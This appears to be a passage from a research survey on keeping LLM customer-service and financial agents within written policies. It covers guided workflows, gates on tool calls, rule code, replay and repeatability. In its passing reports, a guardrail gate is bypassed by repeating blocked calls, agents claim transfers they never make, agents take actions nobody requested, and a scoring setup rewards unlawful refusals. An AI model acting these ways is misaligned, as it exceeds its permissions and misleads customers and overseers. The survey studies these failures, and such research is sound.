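Small differences on these tasks are often due to chance. With 50 airline tasks, each task accounts for two percentage points of pass^4. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* compares runs of the airline tasks with and without a rule gate and reports ten attempts that passed without the gate but failed with it. In six of the ten, the gate had not refused anything. ToolGuard's effect on permitted changes is much larger than this noise, but the six-point rise in pass^4 may not be.

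### A guide that follows the whole case

PolicyGuide, which the same KAIST team published in August 2026, intervenes earlier than PolicyGuard. The team had GPT-5.4 turn each policy into a graph of steps, with arrows showing which steps may follow each one. The airline graph has 158 steps. Each step has a condition that shows when the agent has completed it.

The telecom procedure for an overdue bill is an example of what such a graph contains. The agent must check that the bill is overdue, send the customer a payment request and tell them to look for it. It may take the payment only after the customer accepts the request, and must then check that the bill shows as paid. If the company has suspended the line, the agent may restore it only after the customer has paid all overdue bills, and must then ask the customer to restart the phone.

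During a conversation, PolicyGuide works like this:

1. Whenever the customer sends a message, a second model, called the verifier, reads the conversation and the saved position of each open request.
2. Starting from that position, it judges whether each step's condition holds. It accepts the customer's word for choices and consent, but facts such as eligibility must come from a tool result.
3. It stops at the first step that the agent hasn't completed and writes an instruction, such as "ask for the customer's user ID".
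4. Code saves the new position and updates the list of write tools that the agent may call.
5. If the agent tries a write call that isn't on the list, code removes the call and runs the verifier again.

This is a guided workflow. Code tracks where each request stands, but one model checks whether the agent has completed a step and another chooses what to tell the customer. *STAGE* (2026) is closer to a fixed procedure. Its code moves through the graph and calls the model only for bounded tasks, much like Alibaba's blueprints.

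PolicyGuide's gate on write calls is also weak. After it blocks one unauthorised change, it switches off until the customer's next message. Kang and colleagues tested this by forcing the agent to repeat a blocked call immediately, and all 13 repeats went through. They designed the gate this way so the agent could recover from a mistake without getting stuck, but a company could not rely on it to enforce a payment limit.

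PolicyGuide offered some protection against dishonest customers. On 20 airline tasks in which the simulated customer lied to get a forbidden change, the customer succeeded in 20% of attempts against the unguided agent, 12.5% against PolicyGuard and 8.7% against PolicyGuide. An airline would still want ordinary code to block the remaining 8.7% where possible.

### Why telecom gained most

The gains varied greatly between the three areas. The table compares pass^4 for GPT-5.4 with the share of ordered requirements, where the agent must wait for the outcome of another required step before acting.

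| | Ordered requirements | Unguided | PolicyGuard | PolicyGuide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telecom (114 tasks) | 27 of 50 (54%) | 0.19 | 0.20 | 0.61 |
| Airline (50 tasks) | 2 of 43 (4.7%) | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.62 |
| Retail (114 tasks) | 1 of 28 (3.6%) | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.61 |

Telecom troubleshooting mostly consists of diagnosing the fault, trying a repair, and then testing again. The agent completed only 3 of the 71 permitted telecom changes in each of four attempts without guidance, compared with 39 with PolicyGuide.

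The retail policy also has many requirements, but their sequence seldom matters. Before cancelling an order, the agent must know that the order is still pending, have an acceptable reason and get the customer's confirmation. A check at cancellation can cover all three. PolicyGuide's gain in retail was two tasks out of 114, which could easily be chance.

Three areas are too few to establish a pattern, and the share of ordered requirements can't explain why airline gained 16 points and retail only two. In PolicyGuard's airline results, a check that read the conversation before each write call gained 12 of the 16 points on its own, and the other four amount to two tasks. In telecom, the same check gained one point, while the full guide gained 42. The evidence that following the whole procedure helps therefore comes almost entirely from telecom.

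That evidence is also narrow for a set of 114 tasks, because the same few faults recur across them. Barres and colleagues generated the telecom tasks by combining faults, such as airplane mode being on, from 15 groups. A guide that handles one fault well therefore improves results on many tasks.

The guide costs $0.34 per retail conversation in model fees and lengthens the average conversation from 35 to 194 seconds. A shop with 20,000 returns a year would pay about $6,800 for a gain in completed tasks that was indistinguishable from zero in the experiment. A phone company with long troubleshooting procedures would pay $0.56 per conversation, which looks like a much better deal.

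### Why a check at the last step can come too late

Kang and colleagues also prove a theorem about when a check can keep an agent within a procedure. A partial conversation is valid if the agent could still complete it in a way that follows the policy, and $P$ is the set of all valid partial conversations. The agent's next action, $e$, is a first deviation if the conversation so far, $\tau$, is in $P$ but the conversation with that action added, $\tau e$, is not.

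The theorem applies to a verifier that never misjudges an action and whose refusals always hold. Such a verifier keeps every conversation valid if and only if it runs before every possible first deviation.

If the verifier runs before every first deviation, it blocks each one, so the conversation never leaves $P$. If it misses even one, the agent can take that action and leave $P$. No continuation can then make the conversation compliant, because if one could, the conversation would still have been in $P$ after that action.

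Suppose the kettle shop's policy tells the agent to get a photo of the damage before it tells the customer to throw the kettle away. If the agent does this in the wrong order, a gate on the payment tool can't catch the mistake, because the agent has only sent a message and hasn't called the tool. The gate can block the refund when the agent later proposes it, but by then the customer has thrown the kettle away. By contrast, if the policy requires an identity check only at some point before payment, the gate can hold the refund until the agent has done the check.

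The theorem follows almost directly from its definitions, but it gives builders a useful test. For each required step, they can ask whether the agent could still correct any failure at the moment of the write action. If it could, a gate on that action is enough. Otherwise, either code that fixes the order of the earlier steps or a guide has to control them.

The theorem doesn't guarantee that PolicyGuide works. PolicyGuide's verifier can misjudge a step, and the agent can ignore its advice. The verifier also normally runs once per customer message, even though the agent may take several actions before the next message.

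### The graph without tracking, and tracking without the graph

PolicyGuide combines a graph with an outside verifier that tracks progress through it. To see which part helps, Kang and colleagues removed each in turn. One version removed the verifier, so the agent got the graph in its prompt and had to track its own progress. Another kept the verifier running after every customer message but gave it the original policy text instead of the graph. The researchers used a 40-task subset for retail and for telecom.

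| Tasks passed in all four attempts | Airline (of 50) | Retail (of 40) | Telecom (of 40) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unguided agent | 23 | 23 | 10 |
| Graph in the agent's prompt | 24 | 14 | 13 |
| Outside tracking, no graph | 26 | 23 | 14 |
| Both (PolicyGuide) | 31 | 29 | 27 |

Neither part helped much alone. The difference was largest for permitted changes in telecom, where PolicyGuide passed 13 of 19 tasks, while the unguided agent and both partial versions each passed 1. In retail, the agent did worse with the graph alone than with no guidance, perhaps because it lost track of where it was among 104 steps, most of them irrelevant to the customer's request.

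The retail column also shows that results from only 40 tasks can be unreliable. PolicyGuide leads the unguided agent by six tasks on that subset, but by only two on the full set of 114.

In the experiment by Dennis and colleagues, by contrast, a model did better when it had the whole procedure than when LangGraph steered it. The two results are compatible because LangGraph gave the model its instructions one turn at a time, whereas PolicyGuide's agent keeps the full policy and gets advice as well.

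*FlowAgent* (Shi, Cai and colleagues, 2025), a rival system, puts the procedure in the prompt and adds code to enforce parts of it. Its notation mixes ordinary language with code and states which steps must come before others. Some of its controllers show the model in advance which steps it can't take yet, and others reject a step that comes too early. In a hospital booking, for example, the agent can't look up appointments until it has checked that the department exists. Shi and colleagues designed the system for customers who change their minds, skip ahead or don't answer the question, behaviour that a rigid script can't handle.

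Kang and colleagues converted their telecom graph into FlowAgent's notation and ran FlowAgent on the same 40 tasks. It passed 14, about half as many as PolicyGuide. The controllers they used check the order of tool calls and block duplicates, which can't help much when the next step is for the customer to restart a phone. A graph written specifically for FlowAgent might have done better than one converted automatically by the makers of a competing system.

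### Right result, wrong procedure

A correct final database doesn't show that the agent followed the policy. To check whether it did, two of PolicyGuide's authors separately wrote out the order of steps that the telecom policy requires, then reconciled their versions. The team applied the resulting rules to 160 runs of each system, four for each of the 40 telecom tasks.

| Telecom runs (of 160) | Right result | Right result and right procedure |
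|---|---|---|
| Unguided agent | 79 | 28 |
| PolicyGuard | 88 | 21 |
| Graph in the agent's prompt | 78 | 63 |
| Outside tracking, no graph | 104 | 68 |
| PolicyGuide | 142 | 90 |

PolicyGuide did best overall, but 52 of its 142 successful runs still broke the procedure at some point. Those runs would be a problem for an organisation that has to prove it followed its procedure.

PolicyGuard got more cases right than the unguided agent but followed the procedure in fewer. The theorem predicts this gap for a check that runs only before write calls. The agent with the graph in its own prompt solved no more cases than the unguided agent, but when it succeeded, it had followed the full procedure 81% of the time, more often than any other version. Reading the graph seems to have helped the agent follow the steps in the right order, while outside tracking helped it finish them.

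PolicyGuide looks more useful in retail in a similar audit than it did on pass^4. The audit covered successful runs with permitted changes and counted write calls made without a required lookup. The unguided agent skipped a lookup before 48% of its retail changes and 25% of its airline changes. With PolicyGuide, those figures fell to 35% and 16%. The shop's $6,800 would therefore buy closer adherence to procedure, even if customers got nearly the same refunds. But the guided agent still skipped a required lookup before about a third of its retail changes, which is a poor record when code could enforce that step.

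The guide also introduces errors. It failed to reach the right result in 18 of the 160 telecom runs. In ten of these, the verifier told the agent to transfer the customer to a human even though the policy offered a repair. In the other eight, the agent said a transfer was necessary but never made it, which is worse for the customer.

### Whether a stronger model still needs the guide

PolicyGuide's gain on telecom tasks looks less impressive beside GPT-5.4's results without it. In Kang and colleagues' experiment, PolicyGuide raised the share of telecom tasks the agent solved in a single attempt from 38% to 87%. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.4* reports that the model solved 98.9% of the telecom tasks when it reasoned at length before acting, and 64.3% with reasoning turned off.

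Both of OpenAI's figures are well above the experiment's starting point. Different simulated customers or settings could explain part of the gap, since even changing the model that plays the customer shifts scores. But if the same model can reach 98.9% without a guide, PolicyGuide may mostly have made up for reasoning that the agent wasn't doing. An agent that already scores 98.9% also leaves PolicyGuide almost no room to improve the final result.

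Fixing some steps in the workflow might still improve how well a model follows the procedure. OpenAI's score measures whether the phone works at the end, and a model can repair a phone while skipping the consent or diagnosis steps that the policy requires. Nobody seems to have audited whether a model that scores 99% follows the procedure, though that would be the more useful experiment for a regulated business.

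The airline results with other models were similar. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the oldest of the three models, gained the most from PolicyGuide, rising from 0.48 to 0.68 on pass^4. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rose from 0.72 to 0.78, a gain of three tasks, and scored the same with PolicyGuard's simpler check. GPT-5.4 wrote the graph in every case, so it is unclear whether another model would write one that works as well. Newer models have since overtaken all three, and these experiments did not test any of the three with real customers.

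The banking test would be a harder trial for a guide, because the best models still fail about half of it. Sierra found that many models carried out the right actions and then added others the customer hadn't asked for, such as filing a fraud dispute along with a replacement card. A list of permitted write calls could catch these extra actions, if someone could first turn the 698 documents into a graph.

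## Experiments on rule code that overrides the model or replaces written rules

ToolGuard and PolicyGuide can block an agent's action, but the agent then has to find a better one itself. Rule code can also replace the model's answer with its own. This helps only if the code is right more often than the model when the two disagree, which depends on the kind of question and how well the code implements the written policy.

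### A controller that overrules the model

*Policy-as-Skill* (Mohsenzadegan, Tavakkoli and Kyamakya, 2026) describes a system that packages each policy with settings for which documents to search, which answers are possible and when a person must review the case. A language model proposes an answer, and then an optional program called the controller applies fixed rules to the case details and to the requirements and prohibitions in the retrieved policy text. The controller can overrule the model.

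The study tested thirteen methods on 600 tasks, ranging from asking the model without giving it any documents to running the full system. The reference answer for each task was "not allowed", "conditional" or "needs review". To isolate the controller's effect, the study ran two versions of the system that differed only in whether the controller was on.

With the controller off, the system got 53.8% of the tasks right. With it on, the figure rose to 61.2%. The controller changed 401 answers, of which it corrected 181 and spoiled 137. In the other 83, it replaced one wrong answer with another. The results varied greatly by task:

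| Task (150 of each) | Controller off | Controller on | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting conflicts between policies | 40.7% | 100% | +59 |
| Checking compliance | 63.3% | 65.3% | +2 |
| Answering policy questions | 40.7% | 32.0% | −9 |
| Classifying risk | 70.7% | 47.3% | −23 |

The perfect score on conflicts overstates how well the controller works. The reference answer to all 150 of those tasks was "needs review", so a program that always printed "needs review" would also have scored 100%. On the other 450 tasks, the controller corrected 92 wrong answers but made 137 correct answers wrong, and accuracy fell from 58.2% to 48.2%. A simpler method, which gave the model the relevant documents, scored 50.4%.

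The system's results on referring cases to a person have a similar weakness. According to the reference answers, 453 of the 600 cases needed human review. On F1, a measure that balances missed cases against needless referrals, the system scored 0.854 with the controller off and the simpler method scored 0.695. But referring all 600 cases would have scored 0.860, so the system's result doesn't show that it could save reviewers any work.

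The model was a small version of Google's Gemma 4. The eleven short policies were illustrative texts, and a single expert wrote the reference answers. The researchers studied errors on these same 600 tasks while developing the controller, which should have helped it, so its loss on risk classification is more informative.

Mohsenzadegan and colleagues conclude that a controller should act only where the policy is explicit, such as when it forbids something outright or requires a particular document. ToolGuard's loss on permitted airline changes is consistent with this conclusion. Code can easily check whether a document is missing, but few policies define "high risk" precisely enough for code to apply.

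Their results also suggest that better records don't require overruling the model. Adding checks on citations and the audit record raised the share of required fields present in the record from 87% to 100%, while accuracy barely changed, from 53.3% to 53.8%. The researchers chose the required fields, so the 100% shows only that the system records what they designed it to record.

A fallible check has more correct answers to spoil when the model it reviews is more capable. *When Jev Helps and Hurts* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested Jev, a specialised model for questions with few possible answers, as a reviewer of spreadsheet edits by six other models. Its reviews raised GPT-5.4 mini's success rate from 60.0% to 66.4% but lowered the rates of all five others, including GPT-6.1 Sol's, which fell from 87.9% to 81.1%. In one task, Sol correctly left some cells blank, but Jev rejected the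 result and Sol then filled the cells with the word "Keep".

Jev isn't rule code, so the comparison with the controller is loose. But the same researchers also had code recalculate the answers to questions about documents. A calculation has one correct result, unlike the choice to leave a cell blank. With this step, GPT-5.4 mini got 28 of 133 questions right instead of 20, and a further check by Jev or the model itself added only one more.

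### Getting the rules out of the manual

Someone has to write the rules before code can apply them, and that is a big job for public benefits. California's food assistance manual alone runs to 1,395 pages. *AI-Powered Rules as Code* (Digital Government Hub, 2025) reports four experiments by Georgetown University researchers on whether language models could help. They used chatbots and GPT-4o on the rules for Medicaid and for SNAP, which helps people on low incomes buy food.

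The first two experiments tested how well the models could explain the rules. When GPT-4o was given a state's official manual, its answers about SNAP averaged more than 4 out of 5 for accuracy in all six states, but between 1.7 and 3.2 for completeness. These omissions matter if the answers are turned into code, because code that leaves out an exemption would wrongly refuse benefits to people the exemption covers.

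In the third experiment, GPT-4o filled in a template of SNAP rules for Georgia, Pennsylvania and Texas. Relying on its training alone, it got none of the income or asset limits right but did much better on citizenship and work requirements, which vary less between states. When the researchers also gave it passages from the manuals, it got almost everything right. One exception was how long benefits last in Georgia before the household must renew them. The researchers' collection lacked the relevant text, and GPT-4o supplied a wrong value anyway.

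The researchers had to write the template by hand because GPT-4o's output otherwise changed too much with the wording of the request. So people had decided which facts mattered before the model extracted any rules.

The fourth experiment asked for a working program to decide whether a SNAP applicant in Georgia must register for work. The researchers tried three ways of getting one:

| Method | Result | Example of a problem |
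|---|---|---|
| Short prompt with the policy text | Unstable program, wrong results | It used the applicant's school status without ever asking for it |
| Detailed prompt with the policy text | The best program, but only partly correct | It had thresholds written into the logic, which makes updates harder |
| Summary, then outline, then code | Program did not run | Its outline exempted every carer |

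Working in stages made the results worse because each stage lost details. The summary listed people aged 51 to 59 among those who must register but omitted the exemptions for poor health and for looking after a young child. The outline exempted all carers without checking whom they cared for. A program that exempts every carer could run for years before anyone objects, whereas testers soon notice one that crashes.

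This was a small test of one rule in one state, and the researchers had no test cases written by policy experts. GPT-4o is also an old model. Current models write far better code and are much less likely to use undefined variables, but better programming doesn't supply a passage missing from the collection or resolve an ambiguous sentence.

### One income limit, from sentence to code

Real benefit rules combine several tests. SNAP's income limits, for example, depend on the size of the household and can vary if a member is elderly or disabled. A simpler, invented rule is enough to show where interpretation enters:

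*A household qualifies if its monthly income, less childcare costs of up to $200, is no more than $2,000.*

A policy officer could turn it into this decision table:

| Pay and childcare costs both known? | Income after the deduction | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| No | Unknown | Ask for the missing figure |
| Yes | $2,000 or less | Eligible |
| Yes | More than $2,000 | Refuse, with the reason "income over the limit" |

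The first row is already an interpretation, because the sentence doesn't cover missing figures. Another officer might treat an unknown childcare cost as zero and so refuse some families who qualify.

A programmer could then write:

```
def decide(weekly_pay, childcare_costs):
    if weekly_pay is None or childcare_costs is None:
        return "ask for the missing figure"

    monthly_income = weekly_pay * 52 / 12
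    deduction = min(sum(childcare_costs), 200)

    if monthly_income - deduction <= 2000:
        return "eligible"
    return "refuse: income over the limit"
```

The programmer has made two more choices in the code, averaging weekly pay over the year and applying the $200 cap to the whole household. To apply the cap to each child instead, the programmer would change one line to `sum(min(cost, 200) for cost in childcare_costs)`.

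Suppose an applicant earns $520 a week and pays $150 a month in childcare for each of two children. The outcome depends on both choices:

| Monthly income | Cap per household | Cap per child |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly average: $2,253 | $2,053: refuse | $1,953: eligible |
| Month with four paydays: $2,080 | $1,880: eligible | $1,780: eligible |
| Month with five paydays: $2,600 | $2,400: refuse | $2,300: refuse |

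All six results are consistent with the sentence, and three of them are refusals. The choice about averaging needs particular care because Australia's Robodebt scheme went wrong by averaging people's income.

Ordinary testing may not reveal a bad choice. If the programmer who capped the deduction per household also writes the tests, the tests will check for a household cap and the code will pass.

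### Testing rule code against an independent answer

Experienced people encode the same law very differently. *Toward Robust Legal Text Formalization into Defeasible Deontic Logic using LLMs* (2025) recounts an experiment in which three coders independently turned the same provisions of Australian copyright law into formal rules. They agreed on only about 3% of the rules, even after allowing for different wording. That figure probably overstates the practical problem, because two different sets of rules can still give the same result in every case.

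*By Their Fruits You Will Know Them* (2026) compares the decisions instead. Several language models encoded ten legal provisions, and the researchers then selected 148 cases in which the encodings gave different results. Some reflected real ambiguity in the law, while others came from mistakes. For example, under one rule, a contract term drafted in advance counts as "not individually negotiated". Two models treated advance drafting as the only way a term could qualify, although the law allows others.

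A shop could do the same with its returns policy at little cost. It could have three models write the rule separately, run all three versions on last year's cases and ask the policy's owner about every disagreement. This wouldn't catch a mistake that all three versions share.

To catch a shared mistake, the shop needs answers from someone who didn't write the rule. Bae (2026), in *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records*, used such answers from South Korea, where listed companies state in their annual reports whether they count as a small or medium enterprise, a status that brings tax and other benefits. Bae wrote the legal test as code, and its decisions matched 89.1% of the 10,901 company statements checked.

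Bae examined 60 of the disagreements. About a third pointed to ownership rules that the code left out, and about a quarter to companies that had used up a grace period before the data began. In that sample, missing facts accounted for more of the disagreements than misreadings of the law did.

One clause did require interpretation. When South Korea changed the size limits in 2015, companies that had qualified under the old rules could keep their status until 31 March 2018. Companies that outgrow the limits normally get a three-year grace period, but the clause says that those with protected status don't count as small or medium enterprises for this purpose. That could mean they get no grace period while the protection lasts, or that they never get one. The two readings led to different results for 189 of the yearly statements, and the companies followed the stricter reading in 130 of them.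 Bae found no court or ministry ruling on the question.

The companies' statements don't prove which reading is lawful, because companies can misread the law too. Bae's result also depended on an audit that corrected errors in the extracted statements, because the split was close before then.

Four language models also wrote code for the Korean test. Gemini 3.8 Flash's code shows how the choice of answer key can mislead:

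| What Gemini received | Agreement with Bae's code | Agreement with the companies |
|---|---|---|
| No legal text | 93.9% | 86.6% |
| Exactly the provisions it needed | 98.9% | 89.0% |

Giving Gemini the right provisions seemed to improve its code by five points when scored against Bae's own code, but by only 2.4 points when scored against the companies' statements. Part of the apparent gain came from copying Bae's interpretation, including where the companies disagreed with it. An organisation that tests new rule code against its old system also risks mistaking copied interpretations for improvements.

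Simpson, Kozak and Doake (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, compared rule code with models that judged each case directly. Their company, Aethis, is deploying the rule engine they tested. The 225 test cases covered two requirements for UK citizenship, an invented law on spacecraft crews and an insurance exclusion. The leading models got every citizenship case right, but some struggled with exceptions to exceptions. Under the spacecraft law, crew members need 500 flight hours and a licence, unless they are at least 60, but that exemption doesn't apply to orbital missions. Anyone with 1,000 hours is exempt whatever their age or mission. In code, the whole chain is one condition:

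```
(age >= 60 and not orbital) or hours >= 1000 or (hours >= 500 and licence)
```

In March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 decided 61 of the 68 spacecraft cases correctly. The researchers reran each of the seven failures ten times, and the model was wrong all 70 times. A prompt that told it to consider every exemption cut wrongful refusals from seven to four but added 20 wrongful approvals. In April, the model under the same name made errors in 1.5% of the cases.

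The rule engine scored 100%, but its rules were also the answer key, so the score shows only that it ran them correctly. Nine tasks from LegalBench, an outside set of legal questions, gave a fairer comparison. The engine beat each of three leading models across 949 cases, though the researchers chose the tasks.

### Moving a step from judgement to code

An organisation can launch with a model making a decision, then write a fixed procedure in code after a few months if the model's answers follow a clear pattern.

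Fu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving Agentic Workflows via Semantic Decomposition of Complex Tasks*, report a case in which a coding agent replaced a model's decisions with fixed code. The agent revised their program over 725 versions between games in a competition where programs bargain, negotiate and try to persuade one another. For some moves, the program worked out an answer in code and also asked a language model to choose among the legal options. Over one stretch of versions, the model decided 185 times whether a buyer should accept a seller's product, and agreed with the code 184 times. The coding agent then hard-coded those decisions, and the program almost stopped using the model during games.

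Any step can be tested as in this experiment, by running the code and the model side by side and counting the disagreements. However, 185 decisions are too few to rule out a disagreement rate of about 3%, or 600 cases in 20,000. The logs also leave out most failed model calls, so the count covers only decisions for which the model gave a valid answer.

Agreement doesn't mean that both are right. Fu and colleagues' program won the competition, which suggests that its fixed decisions were good enough. But the team changed many things at once and ran no controlled comparison, so nobody knows how much this change helped.

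A game also differs from a refund desk in what counts as success. The competition scored each program only on its own winnings, and the seller program came to recommend low-quality products until it made its first sale. A refund agent scored on money saved could similarly turn an unlawful refusal into a fixed rule. The shop might not notice the error, because a wrongly refused customer may give up, whereas a game gives each player a payoff at the end.

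Building the fixed version can be very cheap. In *Compiling Agent Traces into Typed Workflows for Cheaper and Faster Execution*, García-Carrasco, Sanchis and colleagues (2026) had an agent study records of successful runs on everyday tasks, such as moving an alarm, and turn them into workflows whose steps were ordinary code, choices from a set list, or free text. The workflows solved every new request in the test at about a hundredth of the original agent's cost. Each took three to five minutes to build and recovered its building cost after 31 to 50 uses.

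An eligibility rule would take longer to break even, because someone who knows the law has to check it. Records of past cases show what the agent did, which may not be what the policy requires. *TraceCompiler* (2026), a similar system, produced no workflow in one of its case studies. According to García-Carrasco and colleagues, it produces none when the records don't fully determine an irreversible action. That is a sensible default for payments.

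*Progressive Crystallization* (Malik, 2026) describes the largest practical example, a system in Microsoft's cloud network that handles tens of thousands of technical incidents a month. An agent first investigates each new kind of incident freely. After at least ten successful runs, 90% of which took the same actions, the system can fix the order of steps and keep the model only for interpretation. After 50 more successful runs, it can remove the model altogether if the model's classifications were at least 99% consistent and a person has reviewed the code.

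Fifty runs are a weak test of 99% consistency, because a model that answered inconsistently in 5% of cases would still have about an 8% chance of giving no inconsistent answers in 50 runs. The human review is therefore important.

Over eight months, the share of incidents handled entirely by code rose from zero to about 45%, and the cost per incident fell by more than 70%. These figures come from one company and have no comparison group, but they show that the approach can work on a large scale.

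The system also moves steps back to the model. In one case, a software update changed the format of a command's output, and the code could no longer read it. The system returned that step to the model, then restored the code after a series of clean runs. A change in the law wouldn't trigger this safeguard, because code with last year's income limit would still run without an error. A benefits office that moves rules into code therefore needs to record which provision each rule came from and have someone check the rule whenever that provision changes.

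## Experiments on repeating and reconstructing an agent's decision

A benefits office that records the source of each coded rule can find the rule behind a refused claim and run it again. Auditors would like to do the same for steps that a model judges. They can replay a past case, which means running it again under recorded conditions, to see whether the agent still reaches the same decision. But agents often reach the same decision by different steps, and some repeat a wrong decision exactly. If replay fails, the auditor has to reconstruct the decision from whatever records the organisation kept.

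### Four ways to compare two runs

Khatchadourian (2026), in *Replayable Financial Agents*, separates several comparisons that people tend to lump together as "the agent did the same thing". For the kettle refund, they could turn up these differences:

| What the auditor compares | Example of a difference or fault |
|---|---|
| Verdict | One run refunds $70 and another refuses |
| Set of tools used | Only one run calls the eligibility check |
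| Order of tools | One run pays before it checks eligibility |
| Support for the stated reason | The reply gives the purchase as 40 days ago, but the order record shows 24 |

Two runs with the same order of tools must also have used the same set, but they can still end in different verdicts.

Khatchadourian compared 2,957 recorded runs on two invented financial tasks. In one, the agent triages suspicious transactions. In the other, it repairs faulty data records, sets them aside or passes them to a person. The table shows the share of cases in which every run agreed.

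| Task and model | Runs per case | Verdict | Set of tools | Order of tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transactions, Qwen 2.5 7B | 8 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Transactions, GPT-OSS 20B | 8 | 86% | 100% | 92% |
| Transactions, Claude Sonnet 4 | 3 | 82% | 100% | 44% |
| Data repair, Qwen 2.5 7B | 8 | 94% | 94% | 94% |
| Data repair, GPT-OSS 20B | 8 | 84% | 80% | 74% |
| Data repair, Claude Sonnet 4 | 3 | 84% | 56% | 26% |

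Some of these differences are harmless, since it rarely matters which of two lookups runs first, but others could matter a lot. In a case about a negative share price, all three Sonnet runs set the record aside, but only one called the tool that alerts a person. If the policy requires that alert, the other two runs violated the policy while returning the same verdict. In three transaction cases, GPT-OSS did the reverse, using its tools in the same order every time but changing its verdict.

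The table flatters Sonnet, because more runs give a model more chances to disagree with itself. If a model picks one verdict 90% of the time and another 10% of the time, the chance that $k$ runs all agree is

$$0.9^k + 0.1^k$$

which is 73% for three runs and 43% for eight. The software also filled in a default verdict whenever it couldn't read the model's answer, so some of the agreement may be artificial. And the logs didn't reliably keep what the tools returned, so the study has no results on whether the evidence supported the stated reasons.

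A follow-up, *DFAH-Bench* (Khatchadourian, 2026), also recorded the inputs to each tool. It ran two newer models, GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, three times on each case and measured the average share of runs that matched the most common result.

| | GPT-5.6 Terra | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Same verdict | 95% | 94% |
| Same tools in the same order | 69% | 67% |
| Same tools, order, inputs and results | 52% | 45% |

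The bottom row is worse than it looks, because three runs that all differ still score 33%. In one case, Sonnet called the same four tools in the same order each time and always escalated. But it worded one search differently in the first run and found no history, while the other two runs found an entry summarising 50 similar past cases. An auditor who compared only tool names would have missed this difference. The measure is also very strict, since it counts a reworded note to a colleague as a difference.

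*How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) measured repeatability on 19 tasks with simulated tools. It cites earlier work in which agents took 2.0 to 4.2 different sequences of actions per ten runs, and in which inconsistency predicted failure. An organisation could therefore rerun a sample of cases and send the inconsistent ones to a person.

### Whether fixing the path makes runs repeat

*DFAH-Bench* also tested two small models on local machines, using 50 cases that each required the same four lookups. Eight runs gave identical verdicts, text and tool calls in all 50 cases for one model and in 49 for the other, where formatting failures ruled out the remaining case. The fixed path probably contributed to this consistency, but the models, tasks and settings also differed from those in the hosted test.

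Adding structure to an agent's workflow doesn't always make its decisions more repeatable. *Harness Engineering for Predictable Agentic Systems* (2026) reports a test on four combinations of model and task. The researchers moved each agent through fixed states, allowed one tool per state and checked its output. Repeatability improved in one combination, got worse in two and didn't detectably change in the fourth. They then added a check that rejected any badly formed plan before the agent could call a tool, and all four became perfectly repeatable. A shop that converts its refund agent into a guided workflow should therefore measure repeatability before and after.

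It also needs to decide which differences matter. Mandl, Mandl and Häusl (2026), in *LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes*, propose letting a model vary inside a bounded region that ends in a fixed check. Before the run, the organisation lists the properties of the result that later steps use. If $\pi(y)$ stands for those properties of a result $y$, two results count as equivalent when

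$$\pi(y) = \pi(y')$$

Later steps use only the label the model gives the kettle customer's reason, so two runs that both return "defective" are equivalent even if the model's reasoning differs between them.

This is a sensible way to avoid chasing harmless variation, although Mandl and colleagues only illustrate it with software development and don't test it. The check at the end can let through results that aren't equivalent. "Defective" and "changed mind" are both on the shop's list, so both would pass, and the customer would get $70 in one run and $59.50 in the other. The shop needs other ways, such as repeat runs, to find out how often that happens.

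### Why studies of temperature zero disagree

*LLM Output Drift* (Khatchadourian and Franco, November 2025) reported that two small models, Qwen 2.5 7B and Granite 3 8B, gave identical answers every time at temperature zero, while a much larger model, GPT-OSS-120B, did so in only 12.5% of runs. Each model answered questions about company filings, wrote database queries and summarised client information, with 16 runs per condition. Khatchadourian and Franco concluded that banks should use small models for regulated work and classed the largest model as "non-compliant".

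Han got different results with 32 invented financial cases. A small Llama model running locally at temperature zero gave the same verdict in all 320 runs. Claude Haiku 4.5, which Anthropic hosts, did so in 319 of 320. Claude Opus 5 did so in 959 of 960, even though users can't set its temperature.

The results differ mainly because the studies defined a match differently. Khatchadourian and Franco required identical text, so a single changed comma counted as drift. Han compared verdicts, and each case had only two or three possible verdicts. A large model can therefore do badly on the first measure and almost perfectly on the second. For a refund, the verdict and the amount matter far more than the wording of the apology.

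Consistency also depends on the kind of task. Both studies' temperature-zero figures come mostly from single model calls, whereas an agent that calls tools has more steps at which repeated runs can diverge. At temperature zero, Qwen 2.5 7B was perfectly consistent in the 2025 study but gave inconsistent results on 6% of the data-repair cases in *Replayable Financial Agents*.

Sixteen identical runs are also fairly weak evidence of perfect repeatability, because the true rate could be as low as about 81% by Khatchadourian and Franco's confidence interval. They based their link between model size and drift on five models and didn't isolate its cause. Hosting alone can't explain the difference between Granite, which never varied, and GPT-OSS-120B, which varied most, because both ran on IBM's cloud.

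Han also varied the controls on the local Llama model. A seed is the number software uses to generate its random draws. The scores are the average share of five runs that gave the most common verdict.

| Temperature | Seed | One agent | Ten agents in a chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | Varied | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Not sent | Varied | 0.91 | 0.79 |
| Not sent | Not sent | 0.83 | 0.74 |

The model's verdicts varied when the temperature was not set, and they varied more when ten agents passed reports to one another. A score of 0.74 is poor, because choosing between two verdicts by coin toss would average 0.69 over five runs.

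The gap between the bottom two rows is probably noise, because changing the seed on every run should have much the same effect as not setting one. In a separate test with ten runs per case and default settings, Han got 0.90 for one agent and 0.75 for ten agents.

Han acknowledges that the single failures on the hosted models are too few to give a rate. But they show that customers of hosted models have no guarantee of replay, even with every available control set. Opus 5 now returns an error if a customer sets the temperature to zero, so a bank whose audit procedure relied on that setting would have to change the procedure or the model.

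### When a new version replaces the old one

An auditor usually arrives months after the decision, when the provider may have replaced the model. Han ran the 32 cases on four releases of Claude Opus spanning 185 days. The first two releases gave the same verdicts. The third and fourth each matched only 29 of the 32 original verdicts, and every change was towards caution, such as "hold" instead of "buy". These two releases changed the verdicts on different cases, so the bank couldn't have relied on a single list of affected decisions.

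The new verdicts may have been better, but an auditor can't find out why the bank bought a share in March from a model whose verdict would now be to hold it.

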